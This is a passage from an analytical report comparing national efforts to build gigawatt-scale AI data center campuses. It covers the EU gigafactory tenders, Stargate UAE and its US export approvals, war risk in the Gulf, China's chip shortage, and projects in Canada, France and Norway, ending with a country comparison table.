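Together, the seven gigafactories would have 930 MW at their minimum full size, less than New Carlisle has now. They would have 600,000 H100-equivalents, less than half of the 1.4 million that Epoch AI forecast for Colossus 2 in 2026. Bidders may build larger sites, but the EU won't increase its maximum payment. Bidders may also split a gigafactory between countries, as long as one site has at least 75,000 H100-equivalents.

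### Public money as an anchor tenant

The EU expects each gigafactory to cost at least €4 billion to €5 billion. That fits the American figure of $38 million per megawatt, at which a 150 MW site would cost $5.7 billion. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) explains that about €10 billion of the program's €30 billion would come from the EU and member states, and the rest from private investors.

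Most of the public money for the EU's AI gigafactories is still uncertain. The EU has committed only about €1 billion, which member states are expected to match, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). The EU could add €4 billion for the second phase, but member states haven't yet agreed on the budget that would pay for it.

In 2025 EuroHPC considered grants of up to 35 percent of the cost of the computing equipment. The final rules instead commit the EU and member states to buy computing time over five years, starting when the first phase opens. The consortium therefore has to finance construction itself, but it can show lenders a contract with a reliable customer. According to BTW Media, hyperscalers normally provide this assured demand internally, since they build for customers they already have.

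The public contract is too small to support a gigafactory on its own. For the first phase of a large site, the EU and the host countries would pay at least €400 million, or €80 million a year. At Epoch's annual cost per megawatt, that would cover about half the cost of a 20 MW site or a fifth of the cost of a 50 MW site.

The EU may pay up to €1 billion for a large gigafactory, but a second limit caps its share at 17 percent of the cost of the computing equipment. A consortium would need almost €6 billion of equipment to receive the full amount. At Epoch's prices, a 150 MW site would have only about €3.4 billion of equipment, which would limit the EU's contribution to less than €600 million.

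The consortium has to find other customers for most of the capacity. The rules allow American hyperscalers to be anchor customers and to control the services they run there. Open Future sees a contradiction in this, because the program is supposed to make Europe less dependent on those companies. Without these companies, the gigafactory may be half empty, at least until European demand grows.

Bidders don't need much experience with large sites. Under the draft rules in EuroHPC JU's *AI Gigafactories Info session* (2026), a consortium needed average annual revenue above €200 million and experience building and operating a 5 MW AI site. This lets more European companies compete, but lenders may want stronger evidence that a bidder can manage a 150 MW site.

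### Where the competition stands

In October 2026, the Commission moved the deadline for bids from 12 November to 3 December after receiving no bids, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The lack of bids is weak evidence of low interest, because the original deadline was still three weeks away and companies often submit large bids at the last moment.

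On 5 November EuroHPC extended the deadline for medium sites again, to 4 February 2027. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) explains that member states needed time to finish their budget procedures and submit financial commitments. The deadline for large sites stayed at 3 December. EuroHPC isn't known to have published how many bids it received.

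Companies have joined some consortia and left others. *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (Stan, 2026) reports that Nokia, Telia, Verda, Skeleton and Nscale announced a joint bid in November. In Germany, the telecom company Vodafone and the web hosting company Ionos have left a consortium led by the construction company Hochtief, according to a Handelsblatt report cited in *Vodafone und Ionos verlassen Hochtiefs KI-Konsortium* (Seyfferth, 2026). Hochtief can build a data center, but it now has to find other partners to run the computing services and attract customers.

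The Commission wants the gigafactories to start operating by mid-2028, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026). The rules give each winner up to 18 months from signing the contract to do so. Since bids for medium sites aren't due until February 2027, any winner that used the full period would miss the mid-2028 target. At the indicative power for their first phase, all seven together would have 120 to 270 MW, less than the 300 MW the first Colossus needed in March 2025.

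## What did state backing give Abu Dhabi, and what has the Iran war changed?

The EU needs money from its member states and bids from private companies before anyone can build a gigafactory. Abu Dhabi's government already controlled the land, the utilities and some of the world's richest investment funds. It lacked advanced chips and a customer able to use a gigawatt of them, and both had to come from the United States.

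### Who is building the campus?

The American and Emirati presidents unveiled the UAE-US AI Campus on 15 May 2025, and Stargate UAE is its first gigawatt. The U.S. Department of Commerce announced that G42 would build the campus and several American companies would help operate it.

Reuters reports that Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42. He also chairs the council that oversees AI policy in Abu Dhabi.

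| Organization | Role | Connection to the state |
|---|---|---|
| G42 | Leads the project | Sheikh Tahnoun controls it, and the state investor Mubadala backs it |
| Khazna Data Centers | Develops the buildings | Subsidiary of G42 |
| OpenAI and Oracle | Will operate Stargate UAE | American companies |
| Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank | Other partners | Foreign companies |
| TAQA and EWEC | Expand the power supply | State-controlled utilities |

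The announced site covers 10 square miles (26 square kilometers), more than seven times the area of the Abilene campus. The National reports 19.2 square kilometers, perhaps because it uses a different boundary. Either area could hold 5 GW, which would need about 15 square kilometers at Abilene's density.

In Abu Dhabi, one government ultimately controls most of the decisions that a British developer would have to negotiate separately with a council, ministers, a grid company and lenders. That government can plan power stations for a campus before the campus has any revenue. Neither G42 nor the government is known to have published what the campus will pay for land and electricity, so outsiders can't tell whether it is subsidised, or by how much.

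State backing also let G42 start early. Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025) described construction under way in October 2025, when the American rules for exporting advanced chips to the UAE were still undefined. A private developer would have struggled to borrow for a building that might never receive its chips. By December, more than 5,000 people were working on the site and had poured over 100,000 cubic meters of concrete.

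This pace isn't unusually fast by American standards. If the first 200 MW started in December 2026, it would have taken almost 19 months from the announcement. Abilene's first building took 16 months from land clearing, and Colossus 2, built in an existing warehouse, took less than eight. But the Emirati builders had to work through a war and started without a prepared substation like Abilene's.

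### What did each side get from the agreement?

In 2025 companies needed a US government export licence to ship advanced AI chips to the UAE. According to Reuters, the deal behind the campus would give the UAE Nvidia chips and other American technology, and in return the UAE would cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's data centers in the United States.

The agreement also has security conditions. The UAE promised to prevent anyone from diverting the technology to unapproved users. The two governments said they would strengthen "know-your-customer" checks, in which a data center's operator verifies who is renting its computers. These checks matter because a Chinese company that can't import a chip might still rent one over the internet. The campus's computing power is reserved for American hyperscalers and approved cloud providers.

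The chips came in stages:

| Date | American decision | Quantity |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Preliminary agreement on chip imports | Hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips |
| November 2025 | Export authorization for G42 | Up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips |
| 10 July 2026 | Licence-free access for the UAE government and approved companies | No figure reported |

The November authorization of 35,000 chips was large for the UAE, which had only a "couple of thousand" at the time, according to Mubadala's head, Khaldoon Al Mubarak. But those chips would fill only a small part of Stargate UAE's planned gigawatt. At Abilene's rate of roughly 2 kilowatts per GPU, they need about 70 MW, a third of the first 200 MW. Filling the whole campus would take nearly half a million chips.

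### The July 2026 rule

US export regulations sort countries into groups, and exporters to the most trusted countries can use more licence exceptions, which let them ship certain goods without applying for a licence each time. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, moved the UAE out of two restricted groups and into Country Group A:5. That group gets the most favorable exceptions available, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs in *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE*.

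The rule that upgraded the UAE's export control status still limits the country's access to AI chips. Under a separate approval framework for advanced computing, Washington decides company by company (Morgan Lewis, *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status*, 2026). The approved companies include G42 and its subsidiary Core42, along with OpenAI, Oracle, Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta, Apple and xAI (Freifeld, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, 2026). The Abu Dhabi investment company MGX still needs licences, but the Commerce Department plans to review its applications favorably.

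The change removed a recurring source of delay. US officials had disagreed over licences for companies like G42, partly because G42 might serve Chinese customers. A former Commerce official told Freifeld that the new system does not allow that debate.

Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, objected to giving G42 licence-free access to chips despite reported concerns that technology could reach China. She also said that the royal behind G42 and MGX had secretly bought 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. Supporters of chip exports to the Gulf argue that refusing to sell them chips would push these countries toward China. Amos Hochstein, a former US energy envoy, made that case in October 2025, saying Washington should court such allies aggressively.

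### Would the campus exist without American approval?

Abu Dhabi could have put up the buildings and power stations by itself, and G42 began construction before it had permission to import the chips. But the planned operators are American companies, and they can't install Nvidia chips there without the US government's permission.

If the UAE had used Chinese chips instead, it would have lost its American partners, and China probably couldn't have supplied enough hardware. Even Huawei's large site at Horinger has only a small fraction of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. A gigawatt campus on the scale and schedule of Stargate UAE would therefore almost certainly not exist without American approval.

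Abu Dhabi will still depend on American chip exports after the campus opens. If the owner replaces the chips every four years, as the Carnegie model assumes, it will need those exports for as long as the campus operates. Abu Dhabi controls the land and power for decades, but its chip supply depends on good relations between the two governments, because a later US administration could tighten the rule or remove a company from the approved list.

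Approval can't explain why other middle powers lack gigawatt campuses, though. Group A:5 already included NATO countries and other allies, so Britain, France and Canada had that status long before the UAE did. Emirati diplomacy mostly helped the UAE catch up with them.

The agreement gave the UAE a major AI developer attached to a gigawatt project from the start. Stargate UK had the same developer, OpenAI, but only a non-binding agreement for a few thousand GPUs. Abu Dhabi had more to offer, since its funds can invest both in American data centers and in the companies that use them. Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, describes agreements between OpenAI and Abu Dhabi state institutions, and says that funds in the region are reportedly discussing a share in a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion, which would help fund the Gulf's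 own main customer.

Local demand is harder to judge. The government aims to use AI agents in half of its sectors, services and operations within two years, but a country of about 11 million people is unlikely to need a gigawatt for that alone. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, wants to export AI services and has said the infrastructure could reach about four billion people. EconoTimes points out that this figure is an estimate of potential reach with no published method, and that G42 named no overseas customers in its announcement.

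### Saudi Arabia's Humain

Like Abu Dhabi, Saudi Arabia has ample land, oil and gas, a wealthy sovereign fund and a government that can direct them. Its state-backed AI company, Humain, belongs to the Public Investment Fund, and the oil company Aramco has a 49 percent stake. Humain plans more than 6 GW of computing capacity and says it is on schedule despite the war, according to الاقتصادية's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026).

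The projects with money or customers behind them are much smaller.

| Humain project | Size | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| National plan | More than 6 GW | Announced |
| Substations, lines and grid connections | Up to 1 GW | State loan signed in November |
| Chips under the same financing program | About 25 MW | State loan signed in November |
| Expansion with Nvidia | Up to 84 MW, about 27,000 GPUs | First chips planned for the fourth quarter |

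Even if the two sets of chips don't overlap, they total 109 MW, less than 2 percent of the national plan and about the size of one building at Abilene. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that 50 MW of the expansion is for an unnamed American customer. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) reports that the company gave no contract value. Humain is also planning a very large campus at Neom, a state development on the Red Sea coast. It did not sign its first customer there, the cloud company Nebius, until October 2026, according to Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026).

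The November loans, worth up to $667 million, are an example of a state financing computing infrastructure before customers arrive. Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) breaks them down into $373 million for the grid and $293 million for chips. The grid loan is only about 1 percent of what a gigawatt campus costs, but it pays for a part that can take years to build. At Epoch's prices, the chip loan would cover less than half of the computing equipment for 25 MW, so Humain will need other money even for that.

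Nexithon Technologies sees the loans as a bet that grid connections will become scarcer than chips. A simpler explanation is that power lines take longer to build than chips take to install, so it makes sense to start with the power lines. Either way, Humain is preparing for gigawatt-scale customers, though it isn't yet known to have any.

Chip access may explain part of the gap. In November 2025, Washington authorized Humain to buy as many chips as G42, but Freifeld reports that Saudi Arabia is not in Group A:5. Chip buyers there may therefore have to wait for licences that approved companies in the UAE no longer need. But this difference is too recent to explain the whole gap, because work on Stargate UAE was well under way before July 2026. Abu Dhabi had already attracted OpenAI and Oracle, which probably mattered more.

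### How the war reached the data centers

The United States and Israel began air strikes on Iran in February 2026. Iran responded by firing missiles and drones at Gulf neighbors that host American forces. In March these attacks damaged two Amazon Web Services data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September.

Reuters reports that Iran's armed forces threatened Stargate UAE in April in a video with a map of its supposed location. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the campus is near Al Dhafra Air Base, on the outskirts of Abu Dhabi. The base hosts American troops and was itself a target during the war. Secrecy offers little protection because even commercial satellites can see a project of this size.

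The war has increased the risk to the campus but improved its supply of chips. In *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE*, the Bureau of Industry and Security cites the country's support for American interests, including in the war, as a reason for the July rule. The UAE's alliance with Washington also made the country's data centers a target.

Work on the campus continued. State-backed companies took measures to protect their workers at the height of the war, according to people who spoke to الاقتصادية. But by June 2026, the target for the first 200 MW had slipped from the third quarter to "before the end of this year", according to TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026). The war is a likely cause of the delay because it disrupted the ports of Jebel Ali and Fujairah, but G42 is not known to have blamed it.

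### The revised plan

On 11 September 2026 Reuters reported that the UAE was quietly revising the 5 GW project. It cited six anonymous sources, including an American official, a Western diplomat and industry executives. Four said the single large campus would probably become a network of data centers around the country. Two of the sources expected the first phase to continue at the original site, with some changes to protect it from air attack.

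Officials are considering several kinds of protection:

- Interceptors against drones and missiles, and equipment to jam their electronics
- Blast-resistant concrete
- Extra backup power and cooling
- Underground buildings, and sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data, such as the military's

Putting a data center underground protects its chips better than its cooling and power equipment. Chillers or cooling towers still have to release the chips' heat into the open air, and power lines and substations are hard to bury. An attacker could therefore shut down the data center by hitting its cooling or power supply, although replacing a chiller costs much less than replacing a hall full of GPUs.

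G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned and that the project's details were "subject to continuous review" to meet security and other standards. This is consistent with the report, since G42 could build the first phase on schedule while the government rethinks the other 4 GW. OpenAI said it was making good progress on the infrastructure. Reuters couldn't establish how close the government was to a final plan or how the changes would affect the cost and timetable.

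The American partners have not withdrawn. Combs (2026), in *UAE plans for AI unaffected by Iranian threat to region*, quotes experts at a forum who said that major companies "aren't going to walk away" from the Gulf. Such assurances are easy to give, so OpenAI's new agreements in Abu Dhabi and the American order for 50 MW in Saudi Arabia are stronger evidence that the war has not driven customers out. None of these commitments is known to cover a second gigawatt in the UAE.

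### What would the war cost a data center?

Phillips-Robins and colleagues left the war out of their main ranking, in which a 100 MW data center is worth 3.5 percent more in the UAE than in the United States. They then tested two illustrative scenarios, which they describe as highly uncertain.

| | Short war | Prolonged war |
|---|---|---|
| Construction delay | 6 months | 1 year |
| Increase in construction costs other than computing equipment | 10% | 20% |
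| Annual war insurance, as a share of capital cost | 0.5% | 1% |
| Value compared with the United States | 1.7% lower | 7.8% lower |

The UAE therefore loses about 5 percentage points in the short war and about 11 in the prolonged one. Delay causes roughly half of the loss in each case, judging by the model's American figures and Epoch's construction costs. Over twelve years, the insurance for a 100 MW site would cost about $160 million in today's money after a short war and $320 million after a prolonged one. Higher construction costs would add about $110 million and $230 million respectively.

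Even after a prolonged war, the UAE would rank sixth of the ten countries, ahead of Germany and three others. In a separate test, an 18-month delay alone put the UAE fourth. By these estimates, the war could remove the UAE's advantage without making it a bad location.

But the assumed insurance rates may be too low. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold after the fighting began, to $5 million for $100 million of coverage. If that price is annual, the rate is 5 percent of the insured value per year, five times the rate in the prolonged-war scenario. The table below applies the rates to a $38 billion campus insured for its full value.

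| Insurance rate | Annual cost for a gigawatt campus |
|---|---|
| Before the war (about 0.26%) | $100 million |
| Short-war scenario (0.5%) | $190 million |
| Prolonged-war scenario (1%) | $380 million |
| Estimated price after the fighting began (5%) | $1.9 billion |

The highest figure would add more than a fifth to the $8.5 billion annual cost of a gigawatt. It's probably an upper limit, because owners don't have to insure the full value and prices may have fallen since the spring. Some broader measures of financial risk in the Gulf have stabilized. But insurers also reduced the amount they would cover, and a $38 billion campus in one place may be more than they will insure at any reasonable price.

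Abu Dhabi's government is rich enough that it could also promise to cover war damage itself, which a private developer couldn't do. That would protect investors' money, but an AI company renting the campus would still lose its computing power if its training cluster were destroyed. It may wait many months for new chips and a new building, and could lose customers in the meantime.

The scenarios also concern a 100 MW site. A gigawatt campus puts ten times as much equipment in one place, so a single successful attack could do far more damage. Spreading the equipment across several sites limits the damage from any one attack, though the March strikes hit two separate Amazon data centers in the UAE. Spreading out equipment works best if each site also has its own defenses.

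### Does a dispersed plan still count as a gigawatt campus?

Stargate UAE, the first phase, would still count as a gigawatt campus once all of its capacity is running, because as far as is known the full gigawatt is at one site near Abu Dhabi. None of that capacity is known to be running yet.

The other 4 GW would probably no longer belong to the same campus. The original plan covered 26 square kilometers, which is about 5 km across if square, well within Epoch's 10 km rule of thumb for a single site. But the mountains that could shelter some of the data centers are in Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah, in the north and northeast of the country, much more than 10 km from Abu Dhabi.

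The number of gigawatt campuses in the UAE will depend on how many sites share the capacity, which Reuters doesn't report. Four equal sites would have a gigawatt each, while twenty would have 200 MW each, making them more like ordinary AI data centers than Colossus 2.

The distinction may matter less to an AI developer. Nvidia has trained a model across a distance of 1,000 km, and any two places in the UAE are much closer than that, so dedicated fiber could in principle join sites there into one cluster. The developer would also have to maintain and defend the links.

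Dispersing the sites could weaken the political advantage, though. Each of the UAE's seven emirates has its own ruler and controls its own land, and TAQA and EWEC would not necessarily supply every site. Abu Dhabi is by far the richest emirate and has great influence over the others, but it would have to coordinate more governments and power connections than it did for a single campus on its own territory.

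## What do countries with only some of the advantages show?

Abu Dhabi lacked only the chips and the customer. China, Canada, France and Norway each lack something different. All four have large amounts of electricity and access to money, but none is known to have a gigawatt campus running yet, which suggests that electricity and money are not enough. Canada and France started work on their first gigawatt campuses in the second half of 2026, and a Chinese company has reportedly opened part of one. Norway's best-known project would reach only about half a gigawatt.

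### China's electricity and Huawei's chips

China looks like the strongest candidate. It generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, and its boom in power construction could help it narrow the AI gap (Yew and Wen, 2026, *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*). It also plans to invest about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) in data centers over five years, according to ifeng Tech's summary of a Bloomberg report. At American prices, that would pay for seven or eight one-gigawatt campuses. But the plan averages $59 billion a year, less than a tenth of the $670 billion that Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect the biggest American technology companies to spend on computing in 2026.

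Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips, owns one of the country's largest AI data centers, at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that it has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that 170 MW is in operation at the campus. The estimate excludes one of the campus's three zones, which has too little cooling equipment for AI chips. The other two zones have four finished buildings with enough cooling for 286 MW of IT power. Three of the four appear to be running, based on signs such as moving fans and water vapor in satellite images. The estimate also allows for empty racks, since only about 76 percent of the racks in the Horinger area are reportedly in use.

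To estimate computing capacity, Cottier and Bye worked out from Huawei's sales which chips were available when each building opened. Their estimate was about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the weaker 910B. A 910C has about three quarters the performance of an Nvidia H100.

| | Horinger | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Land clearing | October 2023 | February 2025 |
| IT power in November 2026 | 170 MW | 1,246 MW |
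| Computing capacity (H100-equivalents) | 81,000 | 1,475,000 |
| Computing capacity per megawatt | About 480 | About 1,180 |
| Projected IT power | 351 MW in early 2028 | 1,531 MW in 2027 |

Epoch published the 7 percent figure in early November. It has since raised its estimate for Colossus 2, which lowers the figure to 5.5 percent. The estimate for Horinger is uncertain, with a 90 percent interval from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, but even the upper end is less than a tenth of the estimate for Colossus 2.

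Colossus 2 has more computing capacity than Horinger because it has about seven times as much power and gets about two and a half times as much computing out of each megawatt. If Huawei's chips were as efficient as those at Colossus 2, Horinger would still have only 14 percent of the American site's capacity without more power. Horinger also needs many more chips.

### Is the chip shortage real?

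Cottier and Bye blame US export controls, which stop Nvidia from selling its best chips in China and hold back Huawei's own. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Huawei has put off selling its AI chips abroad because it can't make enough for customers at home. This supports Cottier and Bye's explanation, since a company with spare chips would have little reason to give up foreign sales.

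The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much available in 2026 as Huawei. The gap should narrow to 11 times by 2028 as Chinese factories expand. But even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply that year, its chips would provide only about 11 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's.

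Huawei had sold 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026. Together, they would have less than half the computing capacity that Colossus 2 has now.

Yet the shortage can't fully explain why China has no gigawatt campus. China has about a tenth of the world's AI compute. Epoch's census covers roughly 46 percent of the world total and includes 15.7 GW of IT power, which implies about 34 GW worldwide. A tenth of that is 3.4 GW, and China's chips probably use more because they are less efficient. One owner with a third of those chips could fill a gigawatt campus. But they are divided among Huawei, Alibaba, China Telecom and many others, who spread them across many sites, and the shortage makes it hard for any one owner to get enough for a gigawatt campus.

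### Two Chinese sites at gigawatt scale

In July 2026 the AI developer Z.ai finished building a data center of about 1 GW that uses only Chinese chips, according to TechNode's *Z.ai completes construction of a 1GW-class AI data center using Chinese chips* (2026). Part of it was already running, but the article doesn't specify how much. Its source is a Bloomberg report that cites an unnamed person.

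Probably only a small part is running. Horinger uses about 1.5 kilowatts of IT power per chip. At that rate, using a gigawatt would take about 665,000 chips, nearly three quarters of all the 910Cs that Huawei had sold by March. Z.ai may use newer chips or another maker's, but it would have to pay for them. The company expected about $1 billion in annual recurring revenue, while a gigawatt costs around $8.5 billion a year in the United States.

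Cottier and Bye's findings also make a large operating site less likely. They searched China's main data center hubs and reported in November that only two sites, one in Ulanqab and one in Wuhu, were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. They could have missed a large site, because evidence on China is limited. Most likely, Z.ai has the buildings and power for a gigawatt of chips but only a fraction of the chips.

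DeepSeek, another Chinese AI developer, is building a site of about 1 GW in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* reports that part of it could open in late 2027 or early 2028. The location fits a state program that moves computing to western regions with cheaper electricity. According to TechNode (2026), DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's new Ascend 950DT chips, but the schedule depends on how many Huawei can make. Based on Epoch's estimates for the same chip at Horinger, they would need about 280 MW and roughly match Horinger's current computing capacity. DeepSeek plans to use them to answer users' questions and has no current plans to train models on them.

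In both cases the company found land and a gigawatt of power before it had the chips. Most middle powers, by contrast, can buy the chips but can't connect them to enough power.

### Alberta's limit on new load

Canada has cheap gas, hydropower and open land, and the United States does not restrict its access to chips as it does China's. The first gigawatt campus known to have started construction there is in Alberta, which produces about 60 percent of the country's natural gas. Meta broke ground on the 1 GW AI data center in Sturgeon County, north of Edmonton, on 8 July 2026 (Meta, 2026). Quartz (2026) reports that it will be Meta's largest site outside the United States.

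Nothing at the site is running yet, and the Government of Alberta expects construction of the data center to continue through 2029. Meta puts its investment at more than C$13 billion (about US$9 billion), but that excludes the AI chips and the power plant, according to the Government of Alberta's *By the numbers*. The site covers 1,750 acres, twice the area of the Abilene campus, and could eventually draw 1,800 MW.

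For now, Meta has permission to take 970 MW from the grid. If that covers cooling as well, the first phase would have about 700 to 800 MW of IT power, a little less than Abilene.

That allocation took up most of the 1,200 MW limit that the Alberta Electric System Operator (AESO) had set for new large loads. AESO gave the remaining 230 MW to a data center at Keephills. Every other developer has to wait for new rules, and so does Meta if it wants more grid power. By the end of July 2026, data centers had requested about 19,565 MW, one and a half times Alberta's record peak demand.

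AESO's chief executive, Aaron Engen, justified the limit by saying that connecting every large load would impair reliability (AESO). Alberta's power stations can produce 23,393 MW, well above the province's record demand of 12,785 MW, but much of that capacity is wind and solar power, which can't dependably cover the winter peak. According to the Government of Alberta's *Is Alberta's grid ready?*, the province also had grid alerts during cold snaps before any large AI campus arrived. This supports AESO's general concern, although it doesn't show that 1,200 MW was the right limit.

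A new 932 MW gas plant beside the campus will add nearly as much generating capacity as Meta is allowed to use. It belongs mainly to the energy company Pembina and a Morgan Stanley fund. Enerdata's *Pembina announces FID on 932 MW CCGT project in Alberta (Canada)* reports that the plant should open in the second half of 2030. If the data center is ready earlier, existing power stations will have to supply it until then. The owners chose a combined-cycle plant instead of quick-to-install trailer-mounted turbines like those at Colossus 2.

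Canada weakens the case that cheap gas is the main explanation. The Alberta government quotes an analysis that puts the province's gas at $2 per gigajoule. If those are Canadian dollars, the price is about US$1.50 per million Btu, half the American benchmark. A developer who considered only fuel prices would have chosen Alberta over Texas, but the first building in Abilene, Texas, opened ten months before Meta broke ground in Sturgeon County, Alberta.

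Since June 2026, an Alberta regulation has given priority to projects that bring their own new generation or storage. AESO's *Phase 2A* (2026) indicates that the grid operator was still working out the long-term rules in September. Local councils can also refuse a campus, as Rocky View County did when it rejected a 1,100-acre proposal in September 2025.

### France's gigawatt campus at Fouju

France has a large surplus of nuclear power, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that its government has identified turnkey sites for large AI data centers. It also has a foreign investor, the Abu Dhabi fund MGX. École Polytechnique's *MGX, Bpifrance, Mistral AI, and NVIDIA Launch Joint Venture* (2025) describes a campus near Paris that MGX announced in May 2025 with France's public investment bank Bpifrance, Mistral and Nvidia. The site is in the village of Fouju, and its planned size is 1.4 GW.

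The dates below come mostly from *Calendrier du projet Campus IA* (2026), published by Brie des Rivières et Châteaux, the local group of municipalities. The grid power dates come from RTE (2026), the French grid operator.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | Partners announce the campus |
| October–November 2025 | Public consultation |
| January 2026 | RTE signs a fast-track connection contract |
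| April–May 2026 | Formal public inquiry |
| June 2026 | Mistral reserves up to 200 MW |
| July–August 2026 | Authorities grant environmental and building permits |
| September 2026 | Work starts on the first phase |
| End of 2027 | RTE due to provide 240 MW |
| Early 2028 | First three data centers due to open |
| Before the end of 2029 | RTE due to provide 700 MW |

No computing capacity is operating at Fouju. The local authority says the first phase is under construction, though archaeologists were due to keep excavating 15 hectares until the end of 2026. The later phases are still plans. The partners have also announced a goal of up to 3 GW across France, with a second site to follow, according to Gulf Today's *MGX, Mistral and Bpifrance scale Campus AI to 3GW across France* (2026).

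The partners needed about 15 months to get from the announcement to the building permit, less time than Lancium spent preparing the Abilene site. If the dates hold, construction of the first phase will take roughly a year and a half, close to the 16 months for Abilene's first building. The French planning process therefore doesn't explain much of the gap with Texas, at least for a project with this much political support.

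The grid connection is slower, despite France's large electricity exports. Even under a fast-track contract, RTE needs almost two years to deliver the first 240 MW and almost four to reach 700 MW, half of the planned total. Clemessy's *Campus AI* (2026) describes the substation that its parent, the construction group Eiffage, is building. The substation can eventually deliver 1.4 GW, and the contract is worth more than €120 million. That is a tiny share of the cost of the campus, estimated at €30 billion to €50 billion in a question to the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament.

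The campus may also fall short of a gigawatt of IT power. An unsigned leaflet against the project, posted on LaFibre.info (2026), gives 848 MW of IT power out of a total of 1,200 MW. The ratio is plausible, but the leaflet is not very reliable. It equates the campus's annual electricity use with that of 200,000 homes, which would mean each home used several times as much as a typical French household.

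### Who will use the French campus?

Mistral is the only customer known to have reserved capacity at Fouju, and its share is at most 200 MW, a seventh of the planned 1.4 GW. At Epoch's annual cost, that would come to $1.7 billion, more than the revenue Mistral expected for 2026. Mistral could grow enough to afford this, raise more money or take less than 200 MW. As a partner in the project, it may also get better terms than an ordinary tenant.

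No other customer is publicly known. The partners haven't said they are struggling to find one, and they may not need one yet, since 2029 is still some way off. But they have to find companies to fill most of the French campus, whereas Meta will use its Alberta campus itself. An American company could still take the space, as Microsoft did when OpenAI gave up the expansion at Abilene.

France is nonetheless ahead of most of Europe. In June 2026, Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that all the major AI data centers reported in Europe appeared to have less computing power combined than New Carlisle. They add that France's gigawatt-scale plans will at best match what the industry's leaders built years earlier.

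### Stargate Norway

In July 2025, OpenAI, the developer Nscale and the Norwegian industrial group Aker announced Stargate Norway, a site in Narvik, inside the Arctic Circle. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate Norway* describes the town's plentiful hydropower, cheap energy and cool climate as advantages. The partners planned to install 230 MW of capacity and 100,000 Nvidia GPUs by the end of 2026, and hoped to add another 290 MW later. Even at 520 MW, the site would have been about half the size of a gigawatt campus.

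The firm commitments were much smaller than the plan. Nscale and Aker each committed about $500 million to a first phase of 20 MW, according to Global Construction Review's *OpenAI, Nscale and Aker to build massive ‘Stargate’ datacentre in Norway*. That phase is 9 percent of the initial 230 MW. OpenAI said only that it welcomed the opportunity to be an early customer.

Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI discussed using the Stargate Norway campus but did not reach an agreement with Nscale. In April 2026 Microsoft agreed to rent 30,000 Nvidia chips there, on top of an earlier $6.2 billion commitment at the site. At Epoch's annual cost per megawatt, $6.2 billion would pay for about 150 MW over five years.

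ITPro's *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?* describes the new arrangement as far from the original plan, because the additional chips will start arriving in 2027. Nscale does not appear to have published how much of the 230 MW is running, and the extra 290 MW is still an ambition.

Neither OpenAI nor Nscale is known to have named an obstacle in Norway. Expensive electricity is an unlikely one, because OpenAI chose Narvik partly for its low-cost power. OpenAI's wider cutbacks are a better explanation, and Microsoft's decision to rent more chips suggests that the site was sound. Norway's wealth made little difference, because its sovereign fund can't invest at home.

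### Countries and factors compared

The table rates each country on the explanations considered so far. The ratings are judgments, and some are close calls.

"Grid" means a developer can get a gigawatt of power delivered to one site within a few years. "Fuel" means a large domestic supply of affordable energy, whether gas, coal, nuclear or hydropower. "Speed" is the time from approval to first chips, with "yes" for about two years, "partly" for two to three and "no" for more than three. "Anchor tenant" means a tenant for a gigawatt of capacity, which can be an owner that will use the campus itself.

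| | Grid | Fuel | Speed | Capital | State backing | Chip access | Anchor tenant | First gigawatt campus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Operating |
| UAE | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, since 2026 | Yes | Under construction |
| China | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Reportedly built, partly running |
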